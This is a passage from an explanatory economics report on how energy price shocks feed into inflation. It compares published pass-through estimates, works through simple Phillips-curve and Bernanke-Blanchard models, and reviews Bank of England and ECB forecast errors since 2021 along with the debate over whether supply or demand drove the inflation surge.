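The effect of an energy price rise also depends on its cause. When oil becomes expensive because the world economy is booming, firms' customers have more money to spend, but when a war cuts supply they have less. It also matters how widely energy prices rise. In a May 2026 speech, *Analytical perspectives on energy supply shocks*, Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, compared two shocks that each raise European energy prices by 10%. If energy becomes more expensive only in Europe, the direct effect adds 0.2 points to prices over three years, and other goods and services add 0.4. If it becomes more expensive everywhere, the direct effect is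 the same, but other goods and services add 1.5 points. They add more because foreign producers' costs also rise, so European buyers can no longer switch to cheaper imports, and because the euro weakens in the model instead of strengthening. Lane warns that these figures are in some respects a worst case, since the model assumes that firms can hardly replace oil and gas.

Economists disagree about how much the strength of demand changes the effect of an oil shock on inflation. The Bank of England's April report includes a model in which an oil shock raises inflation much less when there are many unemployed workers for each vacancy. But the model's estimates for high inflation combined with a weak labour market, the situation closest to Britain's in 2026, rest on very few observations. Banerjee and colleagues compared tight and weak labour markets in 27 economies and found no statistically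 significant difference in how much an oil shock affected core inflation after a year. They did find that inflation rose more after an oil shock when either government budgets or interest rates were supporting demand, and these differences were statistically significant.

Inflation at the time of the shock also matters. Arce and colleagues explain that firms tend to absorb small cost increases when inflation is low, but that when it is high, waiting too long to raise prices would reduce their margins. *Inflation thresholds and oil shock transmission in the UK*, by Gaffney, Petrova and colleagues, estimates the inflation rate at which firms' behaviour changes. The Bank's April report uses a threshold of 3.1% from this line of research, and British inflation had averaged 3.3% in the six months before the war. The two figures are so close that a small change to the model could put Britain below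 the threshold.

A government cap on energy prices lowers measured inflation immediately, while cash payments leave energy prices unchanged and help households keep spending, which tends to raise other prices. Forecasters therefore need to know the form of government support as well as its cost.

### What a 10% rise adds to inflation

Published estimates of how much a 10% rise in oil prices adds to US inflation appear to differ by a factor of about two. Barclays expects a lasting 10% rise in crude to add about 0.2 percentage points to consumer price inflation, Catenaa reports. Goldman Sachs puts the figure at 0.28, according to investingLive, and Charles Schwab's *Oil Inflation* quotes a Federal Reserve estimate of 0.4. The Boston Fed's *Reassessing the U.S. Economy’s Vulnerability to Oil Shocks* associates a 33% oil shock with 1.5 points of extra inflation over the next twelve months, or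 about 0.45 for every 10%.

The table compares them with the European figures. The British figure is the 1.2 points that the Bank of England expected from direct and indirect effects, divided by the 56% rise in oil prices. Gas prices rose at the same time, so the figure includes their effect too.

| Source | What rises by 10% | Added to prices (points) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Barclays, in Catenaa | Crude oil | 0.2 | One to two months |
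| US: Goldman Sachs, in investingLive | Crude oil | 0.28 | Not given |
| US: Federal Reserve, in Charles Schwab | Crude oil, permanently | 0.4 | One year |
| US: Boston Fed | Crude oil | 0.45 | One year |
| UK: Bank of England | Crude oil, with gas up about 7% | 0.2 | About six months |
| Euro area: Lane, regional shock | Energy prices | 0.6 | Three years |
| Euro area: Lane, global shock | Energy prices | 1.7 | Three years |

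Much of the disagreement comes from differences in definition. Barclays' figure is close to the direct effect alone. If motor fuel makes up 3-4% of the American basket and pump prices rise by 55% as much as crude, a 10% increase in crude adds about 0.2 points. The estimates covering a full year, which allows time for indirect effects, are close to each other. The Boston Fed's figure uses a different index, personal consumption expenditure, which gives energy a somewhat smaller weight. Lane's estimates start from the price of energy in Europe instead of crude oil and accumulate over three years.

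The choice of estimate still matters for a twelve-month forecast. If oil rises by 50% and the effect is proportional, the American estimates imply that inflation rises by between 1.0 and 2.3 percentage points. That 1.3-point gap is about twice the Bank of England's typical one-year forecast error in 2015-19, and it excludes uncertainty about the oil price itself. Using only the two full-year estimates narrows the range to 2.0-2.3 points.

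But estimates that agree with each other can all be out of date. The Boston Fed estimates that a 33% energy price shock added 2.2 points to inflation before the mid-1980s. Applying that older estimate to a 50% rise today would add 3.3 points to the forecast instead of 2.3. The American economy now uses less energy for each dollar of output, and the effect of energy prices on inflation weakened gradually, so forecasters could not have seen the change in any single year's data.

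Dallas Fed economists start from the amount of oil missing from the world market, rather than from the 10% rule, and work out the effects on oil, petrol and consumer prices in turn. They estimated that the shortage as it stood in April 2026 would raise headline inflation over the four quarters to the end of the year by 0.6 percentage points. This approach suits a war better than a fixed coefficient does, but the forecaster has to assume how long the shortage will last.

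## How macro models carry a price shock into wages and later inflation

A one-time jump in energy prices drops out of the annual inflation rate after twelve months. Inflation in the second year depends mostly on how far wages and other prices have responded by then, and on how much spare capacity the economy has. Economists use the term "second-round effects" for the further inflation that arises when pay, prices and expectations react to the first rise in prices. Greene argued in June 2026 that these effects are the most persistent result of an energy shock, and so the most likely to matter by the time monetary policy takes effect.

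### From prices to pay and back

When prices rise, workers ask for more pay because their wages buy less, or because they expect high inflation to last. Some employers raise pay without being asked, to motivate staff or protect their reputation. Higher pay raises firms' costs, especially in services, and firms pass part of the increase on to customers, who are also workers and ask for more pay in turn. Firms can also start the process by raising prices more than their costs have risen so far, because they expect costs to keep rising and changing prices is costly.

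When a country pays more for the same imported oil and gas, its workers and firms together are poorer. A pay rise moves some of the loss from workers to employers, and a price rise moves it on to customers, but neither reduces the total. Inflation can persist for as long as each side keeps trying to pass the loss on.

The loss of income also reduces demand, which pushes inflation down. Inflation in the second year can therefore be above or below target, depending on which effect is stronger.

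### A Phillips curve with numbers

Two equations are enough to show the process. Suppose the inflation target is 2% and productivity grows by 1% a year, so that pay growth of 3% is consistent with the target. Let *A* be the annual inflation rate and *y* the output gap, which is negative when the economy has slack. Pay growth, at an annual rate, is

$$\text{pay growth}_t = 3 + c\,(A_{t-1} - 2) + b\,y_t$$

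The coefficient *c* is the share of above-target inflation that workers win back in pay, and *b* is the effect of a stronger economy on pay. Firms raise prices in line with pay, less the gain in productivity, plus any cost shock *u*:

$$\pi_t = \text{pay growth}_t - 1 + u_t$$

Here π is inflation within a single quarter, also at an annual rate, so the annual inflation rate *A* is roughly the average of the last four values of π. Combining the equations gives a simple Phillips curve:

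$$\pi_t = \underbrace{2 + c\,(A_{t-1} - 2)}_{\text{expected inflation}} + \underbrace{b\,y_t}_{\text{slack}} + \underbrace{u_t}_{\text{cost shock}}$$

Suppose energy prices rise enough to lift the price level by 2% in one quarter, then stay high. That is 8% at an annual rate, so *u* is 8 in the first quarter and zero afterwards. Interest rates keep the output gap at zero. The table compares a weak pay response (*c* = 0.1) with a strong one (*c* = 0.6). The values are illustrative.

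| Quarter | Annual inflation, weak response | Annual inflation, strong response | Pay growth, weak response | Pay growth, strong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 2.1% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 3.8% |

After eight quarters, the same energy shock has left inflation almost at target in one case and one percentage point above it in the other. By then, energy prices no longer contribute directly to either figure. In the first three quarters, the two inflation rates differ by at most about half a point. Most real firms set pay only once a year, so the difference would take even longer to appear.

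The Bank of England's July 2026 report includes a similar comparison made with its full set of models. The central projection assumes moderate second-round effects, the milder scenario assumes none, and the adverse scenario assumes strong ones. The figures are for the third quarter of 2028, except in the last row.

| | Milder | Central | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual inflation | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
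| Direct contribution of energy (points) | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Private-sector pay growth | 2.6% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Second-round effects at their peak (points) | 0 | 0.2 | just over 1 |

Inflation is a percentage point higher in the adverse scenario than in the central projection, even though energy subtracts slightly more from inflation in the adverse scenario. Pay responds differently in the two, but the adverse scenario also assumes oil prices about 30% higher and gas prices about 60% higher. All three projections use the same path for interest rates. If the adverse scenario came true, the Bank would probably raise rates further, which would reduce the gap in inflation.

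### The model around the curve

The Phillips curve doesn't explain where the output gap comes from. A DSGE model such as the Bank's COMPASS adds equations for spending and interest rates and solves them all together. In the smallest textbook version, there are two more:

$$y_t = E_t\,y_{t+1} - s\,(i_t - E_t\,\pi_{t+1} - r)$$

$$i_t = r + \pi_t + 0.5\,(\pi_t - 2) + 0.5\,y_t$$

*E<sub>t</sub>* marks an expectation formed in the current quarter. In the spending equation, households put off purchases when the interest rate *i*, less expected inflation, is above its normal level *r*. In the other equation, the central bank raises its rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation. An energy shock enters through *u* and raises inflation. The central bank then raises rates, spending falls, and the negative output gap holds down pay and prices.

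Expected inflation also works differently in these models. The curve above bases it on the past, but in a basic DSGE model people look ahead and expect whatever the model itself forecasts. Leaving out a small discount factor, the Phillips curve becomes

$$\pi_t - 2 = E_t(\pi_{t+1} - 2) + b\,y_t + u_t$$

The same equation holds next quarter and in every quarter after that. Substituting them in one by one, and assuming that people trust inflation to return to 2% eventually, gives

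$$\pi_t - 2 = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} E_t\left(b\,y_{t+k} + u_{t+k}\right)$$

In a purely forward-looking model, inflation today depends on current and expected future output gaps and cost shocks. If people expect neither after this quarter's energy shock, inflation returns to target in the next quarter and workers never seek raises to catch up with prices. Modellers know this is unrealistic and usually add some backward-looking behaviour, such as wages that partly follow past inflation. They estimate its strength from past data, so a model fitted to decades of low and stable inflation will tend to predict a quick return to target.

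### What can go wrong

Slack is hard to measure because nobody can observe how much the economy could sustainably produce. Economists infer slack from unemployment, pay and inflation, and revise their estimates for years afterwards. The Bank of England now thinks that the British economy had less slack after 2021 than it assumed in its forecasts. GDP growth beat the forecasts by about half a percentage point on average, partly because expensive energy reduced activity by less than the staff's models implied. Potential output was also slightly weaker than the staff had thought.

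In the two-equation example, with *b* at 0.25, a forecaster who assumes one point of slack that does not exist will underpredict inflation after eight quarters by 0.3 points if the pay response is weak and 0.5 points if it is strong. Part of the evidence for lower slack is the high inflation itself, so the revised estimates came too late to prevent the forecast errors they help explain.

The estimate of the slope *b* can also be wrong. If the economy is running one point above capacity and the true slope is 0.5 rather than the assumed 0.25, the forecast is too low by the same 0.3 to 0.5 points. McLeay and Tenreyro showed that successful monetary policy can make the slope look flatter than it is.

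A change in long-run expectations would have a more lasting effect on inflation. The example assumes that people expect inflation to return to 2%. If they came to expect 3% and built it into pay deals, inflation would settle at 3% even without slack, excess demand or further shocks. British households' inflation expectations had not returned to their historical norms when the 2026 shock began, and Google searches for inflation terms remained unusually frequent. The Bank also finds that expectations respond more to rising prices when inflation is already high.

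The last problem is that the models are linear, so every effect is proportional to the shock. Economists usually solve DSGE models by replacing curved relationships with straight lines that are accurate near the economy's normal state. Suppose an economist estimates the two-equation model from small energy shocks, each raising prices by 0.2%, to which pay responds weakly. Such a shock adds less than 0.01 points to annual inflation after eight quarters, so the model predicts that a 2% shock will add 0.07 points. But if workers who ignore small price rises demand compensation for large ones, so that *c* jumps from 0.1 to 0.6, the 2% shock will actually add 1.1 points. State-dependent pricing by firms causes the same kind of error. The Bank has built separate non-linear models to inform its judgements and scenarios.

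### The two-year errors since 2021

Such errors can add up. When the Bank forecast two years ahead from August 2021 onwards, inflation turned out nearly 2 percentage points higher than forecast on average, and wage growth nearly 3 points higher. The inflation figure is smaller than the 3.9-point bias reported earlier for 2022-25 because it excludes forecasts made before August 2021, several of which were for the 2022 peak. It covers only nine forecasts, for quarters from mid-2023 to mid-2025, when energy prices had already fallen.

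Wrong assumptions about energy explain little of this error. When the Bank's staff reran the old forecasts with the actual conditioning paths, most of the two-year error remained. Wholesale energy prices fell further than assumed in the forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022, which on its own should have made inflation lower than predicted. Import costs explain more of the error. The staff had expected a long fall in global export prices, but the fall was shorter and milder, which added about half a point to the average error in forecasts made up to May 2023.

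The Bank thinks second-round effects probably caused much of the rest. Lloyd, Pill and Potjagailo, in *Inflation targeting and monetary policy in practice*, also link them to the rise in British core and services inflation above 7% in 2023. In a British version of the Bernanke-Blanchard model, second-round effects account for nearly one percentage point of inflation in late 2023. That estimate can't simply be subtracted from the forecast error, because from August 2023 the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) had assumed that second-round effects would fade more slowly than they had built up.

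When wages and inflation both exceed their forecasts, the cause may be second-round effects between wages and prices, less slack than expected, or a permanent change in behaviour. Workers may have become less willing to accept cuts in real pay, and firms may now raise prices by more for a given rise in wages. Later forecasts depend on whether the cause is a permanent change or second-round effects, which fade. In the Bank of England's February 2026 report, published three weeks before the war began, the committee took some comfort from new evidence that changes in wage-setting would not keep adding to inflation.

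The Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts of wage growth were too high by an average of 0.8 points in 2015-19 and too low by 3.1 points in 2022-25. Lowering the forecasts to correct for the earlier errors would have made the later ones larger. A simple autoregression, which has no Phillips curve, also underpredicted wage growth by 3.0 points in 2022-25. An error of that size could therefore occur without faulty equations, though they may have contributed to the Bank's errors.

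### Did the Bank underestimate the links?

Kanngiesser and Willems (2024), in research for the Bank, tested the links between variables directly. They used a two-variable efficiency test that the economists Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh had developed. Suppose the Bank assumes that each extra point of wage growth adds 0.3 points to inflation, but the true effect is 0.5. Whenever the Bank correctly predicts an extra point of wage growth, inflation will be 0.2 points higher than it forecast. A regression of inflation errors on wage forecasts,

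$$\text{inflation error} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{forecast wage growth},$$

would then give a β of 0.2, the amount missing from the assumed link.

Tests of the Bank's forecasts from 2011 to 2024 suggested that it had understated three effects on inflation. Wage growth raised inflation two to three years later by more than the Bank had assumed, and low unemployment also had a larger effect than assumed. Both errors would help explain why inflation stayed so high. However, higher interest rates appeared to reduce inflation sooner and by more than assumed, which would have partly offset the other two errors.

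The Bank of England calls these results "more indicative than definitive". They can change a lot with the sample period and the treatment of outliers, which is a serious weakness because one surge produced most of the large errors. An energy shock that raised the wage forecast and then inflation itself could also create a positive β, even if the assumed link from wages to prices were correct. The Bank's benchmark statistical model, a vector autoregression, shows a similar inefficiency in how it relates wages to inflation.

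The finding on interest rates is also hard to reconcile with the Bank's review of the tightening after 2021. In the review, too, higher rates acted faster than before, but their peak effect on economic activity was smaller. Rates could have affected output less and inflation more, but a single tightening cycle is little evidence for either.

### The assumed interest rate and the errors of 2025

Most of the errors discussed so far came from predicting too little inflation. In 2025 the forecasts began to predict too much. In *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the MPC, partly blames the interest-rate path that the Bank takes from financial markets.

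When risk premia lift the market path for Bank Rate above the path investors expect, policy in the forecast looks very tight and pulls inflation down in the second and third years. Yet the Bank's published forecasts had inflation ending close to 2%. Staff using COMPASS could account for those forecasts only with a series of positive demand shocks that offset the tight policy.

In effect, the forecasts assumed a recovery in demand that nobody had explicitly predicted. Part of this assumed recovery was a rebound in consumption and investment as the economy grew and interest rates fell, but households kept saving. From February 2025 to February 2026, inflation was lower and slack greater than forecast, and the Bank repeatedly revised both forecasts. Because staff built each forecast by adding news to the previous one, distortions could accumulate from one round to the next. Taylor concludes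 that a central bank shouldn't have to predict shocks to make its forecast consistent.

Taylor objects to reading the path of market rates as a prediction of Bank Rate and then relying on implied demand shocks to bring inflation back to target. He does not object to including market rates in a forecast. Mortgage lenders price their loans from these rates, so a higher risk premium reduces spending whatever the Bank later does with its own rate.

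The argument explains why the errors were one-sided, but the evidence for it is limited. Taylor measures the distortion in the second half of the forecast period, which had not yet happened when he spoke in June 2026, because the oldest forecast was only about sixteen months old. As he acknowledges, high saving could also reflect worries about tariffs and the economy. If so, it would have caused errors whatever interest-rate path the forecast assumed.

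In the Bank of England's July 2026 simulations, inflation in the central projection slips to 1.8% in late 2028 with the market path, but stays at about 2% with a path that is similar for a year and lower afterwards. On these numbers, the choice of path changes the inflation forecast by a few tenths of a point, much less than the two-year forecast errors since 2021.

Taylor would replace the market path with one from the staff's own models, as Sweden's central bank does. This is close to Coroneo's proposal and would make the interest-rate assumption steadier, but future rates would still be unknown.

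### Watching for second-round effects in 2026

When the war pushed energy prices up again, the two main unknowns in the British forecast became energy prices themselves and the strength of second-round effects. In April the Bank of England saw a risk that these effects would be substantial, but its Monetary Policy Committee also judged that weak demand for labour would help to contain them.

Taylor compared nine combinations of energy path and wage-price response and found that the response made little difference to inflation in the first twelve months, with differences appearing in the second and third years. The early data therefore could not show how strongly wages and prices were responding. Because interest rates also work with a delay, the committee had to set them before it could find out.

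In July the Bank published a list of indicators to monitor. Some describe the economy when the shock arrived, such as labour market slack, profit margins and how closely households follow inflation. Others track how firms are setting prices and pay. The early readings were reassuring:

- Firms expected to raise their own prices by 3.9% over the next year, up from 3.5% before the war. The rise of 0.4 points was well below the extra inflation of just over one point that the staff expected from energy's direct and indirect effects by the end of 2026. Over the comparable months of 2022 it had been 1.2 points.
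- Firms expected pay growth of 3.4% over the next year, compared with the 4% they reported for the past year. Pay expectations had been flat since January, however, and might have fallen without the war.
- Household inflation expectations rose by less than in 2022 but by more than after the 2011 oil shock, and had begun to fall back.

The Bank's staff also tested whether price rises were spreading. If only energy-intensive products become more expensive, a few large increases pull the average far above the typical price change. The average can be high without that gap if firms everywhere are raising prices. Across 85 categories of consumer prices, average increases in 2022-25 were larger than a few large increases alone could explain, but those in the first half of 2026 were not. Another measure, which gives more weight to prices that change rarely and to products that many other industries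 use, was 2.8% in June, down from a peak of 7.5% in December 2022 and slightly below its 2000-19 average of 3.0%.

Forecasters should have expected these indicators to be low in July whether or not second-round effects were coming. Broad price rises have tended to follow energy shocks after a short delay, and most British firms had agreed their 2026 pay deals before the war.

By November the Bank of England expected inflation to reach about 5% by the middle of 2027, mostly because of the direct effects of energy prices. That was higher than the 4.5% peak in the adverse scenario it had published three months earlier. The Bank still found few signs of second-round effects on how firms set wages and prices, and even the indirect effects had been limited, including in food. But several measures of services inflation and pay growth had stopped falling, and the economy had been stronger than expected.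 The committee raised Bank Rate to 4% because it judged that the larger energy shock had made second-round effects more likely.

The decision also reflected doubts about the slack that the more optimistic forecasts relied on. In her October speech *Learning about earnings*, Greene pointed out that vacancies were low relative to unemployment, which suggests that workers have little bargaining power, but that the wider economy had held up surprisingly well, which suggests less slack. She expects no clear evidence on pay until early 2027. The Bank's survey of pay plans is due in February, and firms agree most of the year's settlements in January and April.

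## How much of the error came from supply shocks

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then drift back towards 2%. Inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank's staff later updated the old forecast with actual energy prices and estimated that these explain about half of the error. They estimated that other global price rises explain most of the rest.

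### What a counterfactual can separate

Suppose that each 1% rise in energy prices really adds *b* points to inflation, but that the forecaster's model adds *m* points. The forecaster assumed that energy prices would rise by *a* per cent, and they rose by *x* per cent. Leaving everything else aside, the forecast error is

$$bx - ma = m(x - a) + (b - m)x$$

Rerunning the same model with the correct energy prices removes the error from the wrong price assumption, *m*(*x* − *a*), but not the error from the model's wrong coefficient, (*b* − *m*)*x*.

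Suppose a model adds 0.06 points to inflation for each 1% rise in energy prices, when the true effect is 0.10 points. If the forecaster assumed that energy prices would rise 10% and they rose 60%, the forecast included 0.6 points of inflation from energy and the outcome included 6.0, an error of 5.4 points. Rerunning the model with the actual prices removes 0.06 × 50, or 3.0 points, of the error. The remaining 2.4 points come from the model's underestimate of the effect of energy prices.

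Now suppose the forecaster has since corrected the coefficient to 0.10 and uses the new model to estimate the effect of the price surprise. This removes 0.10 × 50, or 5.0 points, and leaves only 0.4 points of error. Most of the old model's mistake is then attributed to the surprise in energy prices. To judge the old model, an evaluator therefore has to rerun that model, not the corrected one.

### The August 2021 forecast

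The table shows how the Bank of England accounts for the peak error.

| Source of the error | Percentage points | How the staff estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | About 4 | The 2025 version of COMPASS |
| Global export prices, usual effect | Nearly 1 | The models of August 2021 |
| Global export prices, extra effect | Perhaps 2 | Staff analysis of which prices rose |
| Everything else, on balance | Just over 1 | Remainder |

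These parts come from different methods, so the remainder is approximate. It also understates the other upward errors, because Bank Rate rose much further than the forecast assumed, which held inflation down.

The staff estimated energy's effect with a model they had improved after the surge. They also entered energy's actual direct contribution to consumer prices instead of having the model estimate household bills from wholesale gas prices. These choices are sensible for measuring how much energy mattered, but they do not show that the Bank would have forecast well in 2021 if it had known future gas prices. Even with that knowledge, the models of the time would probably have missed some of the inflation included in the 4 points.

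Global export prices (what Britain's trading partners charge for exports other than fuel) rose sharply as consumers bought more goods than disrupted supply chains could deliver and as energy costs increased. In the models of August 2021, this unexpected rise adds nearly one percentage point to British inflation. The staff think the true effect was about three points, because firms passed on import costs faster and more fully than usual. Raising prices was easier because nearly all companies faced the same cost increases, some products were scarce, and demand was strong.

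The extra two points are an error in pass-through, like the (*b* − *m*)*x* term above. A forecaster who had known every future export price would still have made this error. So even if we treat the whole energy estimate as unforeseeable, about a quarter of the peak error came from misjudging how British prices would respond.

### The ECB's account of its errors

ECB staff reached a similar conclusion about their own forecasts early in the surge. Their December 2021 inflation projection for the following quarter was 2.0 percentage points too low, the largest one-quarter-ahead miss since the projections began in 1998. *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections of Eurosystem and ECB staff?* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2022) attributes about three-quarters of the recent errors, on average, to wrong assumptions, mainly about energy. The assumptions and related energy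 errors contributed 1.6 points to the 2.0-point miss, compared with a usual 0.2 points before the pandemic.

But this energy share is broadly defined. Gas and oil prices had moved so closely together that the staff had used one oil price assumption for both. In 2021 the two diverged, and by the last quarter wholesale gas cost 540% more than a year earlier. Chahad and colleagues therefore treated any part of the energy error that oil prices and the exchange rate did not explain as the direct effect of gas and electricity. That part includes mistakes about how quickly suppliers would pass on wholesale prices. In some countries, they passed on wholesale electricity prices almost immediately, when it had historically taken three to twelve months.

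The staff later modelled gas separately, which allowed a cleaner test. The ECB (2024) found that even with perfect foresight of oil and gas prices, the models would have predicted far too little energy inflation in 2022 and far too much in early 2023. Wrong oil price assumptions typically explained about 90% of the error in forecasting energy inflation one quarter ahead before the pandemic, but only about 40% in 2020-23. Gas prices account for part of the drop. The rest probably reflects the complicated way European countries set household tariffs, government measures to limit bills, and a response to very large shocks that linear models cannot capture.

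### The Bernanke-Blanchard model

A counterfactual for energy prices gives little detail about how a shock spreads to wages. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard built a small model for this purpose. Leaving out most of the time lags, its four equations are roughly

$$w_t = S_t + a\,v_t + c\,U_{t-1}$$

$$\pi_t = w_t - q_t + z_t$$

$$S_t = d_1 S_{t-1} + d_2 L_t + (1 - d_1 - d_2)\,\pi_{t-1}$$

$$L_t = g\,L_{t-1} + (1-g)\,\pi_{t-1}$$

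Wage growth *w* depends on the inflation people expect over the next year, *S*, and on labour market tightness, *v*, usually measured by vacancies per unemployed worker. It also depends on *U*, the amount by which inflation over the past year exceeded expectations, because workers may try to catch up. Price inflation π equals wage growth, minus productivity growth *q*, plus price shocks *z*. These shocks are shortages and changes in energy and food prices relative to wages. In the American version, shortages are measured by how often people search Google for the word "shortage". Long-run expectations *L* respond to past inflation unless *g* is 1, in which case economists call them fully anchored.

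In this model, after its direct effect, an energy shock can keep inflation high only by raising wages, through expectations and catch-up. A tight labour market adds to wage growth every quarter it lasts, so its effect starts small but persists.

*What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2025) concludes that price shocks caused most of the American surge in inflation, and that the labour market had a smaller but more persistent effect. Ten central banks fitted the same model to their own economies, and *An Analysis of Pandemic-Era Inflation in 11 Economies* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2024) reports much the same pattern in nearly all of them. In most countries, an energy shock added only slightly more to inflation than energy's share of the consumer basket implies, and workers' attempts to make their wages catch up with prices had almost no measurable effect. Labour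 market tightness contributed almost nothing in Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain or Belgium.

Belgium is a useful test because most wages there rise automatically with prices. Between late 2019 and mid-2023, Belgian wages rose by 17.8%, compared with 7.5% in the euro area as a whole. Prices in Belgium still rose by about as much as in the euro area, because firms accepted lower profit margins. Belgian firms compete with neighbours who use the same currency, so the same may not happen in a larger economy.

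Even if each shock faded quickly, inflation lasted partly because new shocks kept arriving. Energy prices rose first, followed by shortages and then higher food prices, which were still pushing inflation up in 2023. Bernanke and Blanchard conclude that economists who called the inflation transitory were right about the effect of a single shock but did not anticipate that there would be a series of them.

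Running this model with and without the feedback from prices to wages suggests that second-round effects added nearly one percentage point to British inflation in late 2023. That is small compared with the 2022 peak, but it is a large error for a central bank trying to return inflation to 2%.

Bernanke and Blanchard also found little sign that their model's coefficients changed after 2019, although the unexplained movements in prices grew larger. This seems to conflict with the Bank's finding that import costs had an unusually strong effect. The results may differ because Bernanke and Blanchard's model includes shortages. Price rises can then be attributed to a shortage shock, when in a model without shortages they would have to appear as unusually strong pass-through of import costs.

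The model explains inflation only when given energy prices, food prices, shortages and labour market tightness, which a forecaster in 2021 did not yet know. It also doesn't explain why they changed. If government spending sets off a boom that raises oil prices and causes shortages, the model counts these as price shocks, even though demand caused them.

### The case for demand

*The drivers of post-pandemic inflation* (Giannone and Primiceri, 2024) attributes more than half of the rise in American inflation, and an even larger share of the rise in the euro area, to demand. Giannone and Primiceri fitted a statistical model of output and consumer prices to data for 1997-2019, used it to forecast the years after 2019, and divided the forecast errors between supply and demand. They separated the two using sign restrictions, which require supply shocks to move prices and output in opposite directions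 and demand shocks to move them together.

The European result is surprising for a region that had just lost much of its Russian gas. Giannone and Primiceri explain it by the way central banks respond to inflation. Suppose supply and demand follow

$$\text{inflation gap} = 0.5 \times \text{output gap} + u \qquad\qquad \text{inflation gap} = -k \times \text{output gap} + d,$$

where *u* is a cost shock, *d* is a demand shock and *k* is small if the central bank fights inflation hard. A cost shock of 3 points with *k* = 0.1 lowers output by 5% and adds only 0.5 points to inflation, because the bank accepts a deep slump to stay near its target. With *k* = 1, the same shock lowers output by 2% and adds 2 points to inflation.

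Suppose *k* was 0.1 before the pandemic, and inflation then rises by 2 points while output falls by 2%. An economist who still uses 0.1 will conclude that supply added 0.5 points to inflation and a demand shock added the other 1.5. But a cost shock alone would produce the same figures if the central bank had become more tolerant of inflation, raising *k* to 1.

Giannone and Primiceri accept this and count the extra tolerance as a demand force, since the central bank is choosing to support spending. In a version of the model with interest rates, they estimate that if the ECB had followed its pre-pandemic habits, euro area inflation would have peaked at about 6% instead of 9%, and output would have been about 1% lower on average. This definition is reasonable for judging a central bank but less helpful for explaining a forecast error, because a forecaster surprised by an energy shock and a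 mild policy response to it may still have judged correctly how much consumers wanted to spend.

They also respond directly to Bernanke and Blanchard. Energy prices usually rise in a boom, so treating them as an outside cause hides the role of demand. When they added energy prices to their model, demand explained most of the rise in energy inflation, while disruptions to energy supply made a smaller contribution that peaked around the Russian invasion. This calculation counts a worldwide boom as demand. For a British forecaster, though, the foreign part of that boom raises import prices, which affects costs in much the same way as a supply shock.

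### Why sign restrictions barely settle the question

The example with two values of *k* shows a general problem: the same inflation and output figures can fit very different combinations of supply and demand. Read (2026), in *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation*, measured how different. Many versions of Giannone and Primiceri's model fit the data equally well and obey the sign restrictions. They averaged across these versions, giving each an equal chance on a particular scale. Read kept their data and model but reported the whole range of answers, in percentage points at each region's inflation peak:

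| | United States, spring 2022 | Euro area, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Supply's contribution, averaged | A little under half | 2.4 |
| Supply's contribution, full range | 0.2 to 7.3 | About 0 to 6.8 |

The American data are consistent with supply shocks having caused almost none of the error or almost all of it. Read also tested the claim that demand contributed more than supply in every quarter from spring 2021 to spring 2022. The claim's probability was about 50% with the equal weighting, but ranged from zero to 99% with other weightings that fit the data just as well.

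The range is so wide because past surprises in prices and output were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.23 in the United States. If they had lain close to a downward-sloping line, economists could have taken that line as the demand curve and measured its slope. With a weak positive correlation, the sign restrictions allow a demand curve of any slope from flat to vertical. The flat curve central to Giannone and Primiceri's argument therefore depends on their averaging and on the belief that central banks had fought inflation hard, which is plausible but which the sign restrictions alone do not establish.

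Adding more detail seldom narrows the ranges, which stayed wide in the versions with energy prices and interest rates. Read also found little information in most of the 136 categories of American consumer spending he examined. A rare exception was food that farmers grow and eat themselves, where prices and quantities almost always moved in opposite directions. Its price rose by 28.4% in the year to March 2022, after allowing for its normal trend, and supply shocks accounted for 23.9 to 25.1 percentage points of that.

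Read's result removes one piece of evidence against the supply explanation without adding any for it. In the ECB's larger model, supply accounts for most of the rise in core inflation, with demand important from 2022, but Giannone and Primiceri object that models of this type contain so many supply indicators that they overstate supply's role. Any precise split between supply and demand relies on assumptions beyond the direction in which prices and output moved.

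### Arrival and persistence

Forecasters often say that supply shocks made their errors unavoidable, which is a fair defence of failing to foresee the shocks. Wholesale gas prices in Britain rose by more than 600% in the year to January 2022, before Russia invaded Ukraine, and futures prices had not implied such a rise. Central banks had no obvious source of better information.

The defence is weaker if demand was the main cause, because much of the stimulus was public knowledge. Giannone and Primiceri cite an estimate that the fiscal response to the pandemic was about 10% of GDP in the United States and 7% in the euro area. A minority of economists warned in 2021 that spending on this scale would overheat the economy. But Bernanke and Blanchard estimate that the labour market at first added much less to inflation than these economists expected, so their forecasts may have been closer partly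 for the wrong reason.

Forecasts made after the energy surge were also worse than usual, so the failure to foresee shocks was not the only problem. By then forecasters could see the shock and had to judge how far and how long it would spread. The Bank's two-year forecasts stayed too low on average, and wrong conditioning paths explain little of that error. The Bank's staff calculated this with the models in use when they made each forecast, so the result does not rely on hindsight, as the energy estimate for August 2021 does.

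Some of this later error was also unavoidable. There was a further shock to food prices in 2022 and 2023, and nobody had recent experience of how workers would respond to inflation above 10%. But forecasters who know they lack such experience can at least say that inflation might persist, and widen their stated uncertainty.

### A shock announced in advance

The American tariffs of 2025 show how well forecasters do when they know a cost shock is coming. A tariff is a tax on imports, and the government announced most of the new ones. Someone who knows the rate can estimate the effect on prices with simple arithmetic. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), imports are about 14% of the American economy, so a tariff increase averaging 10% would raise prices by about 1.4% if importers passed it on in full.

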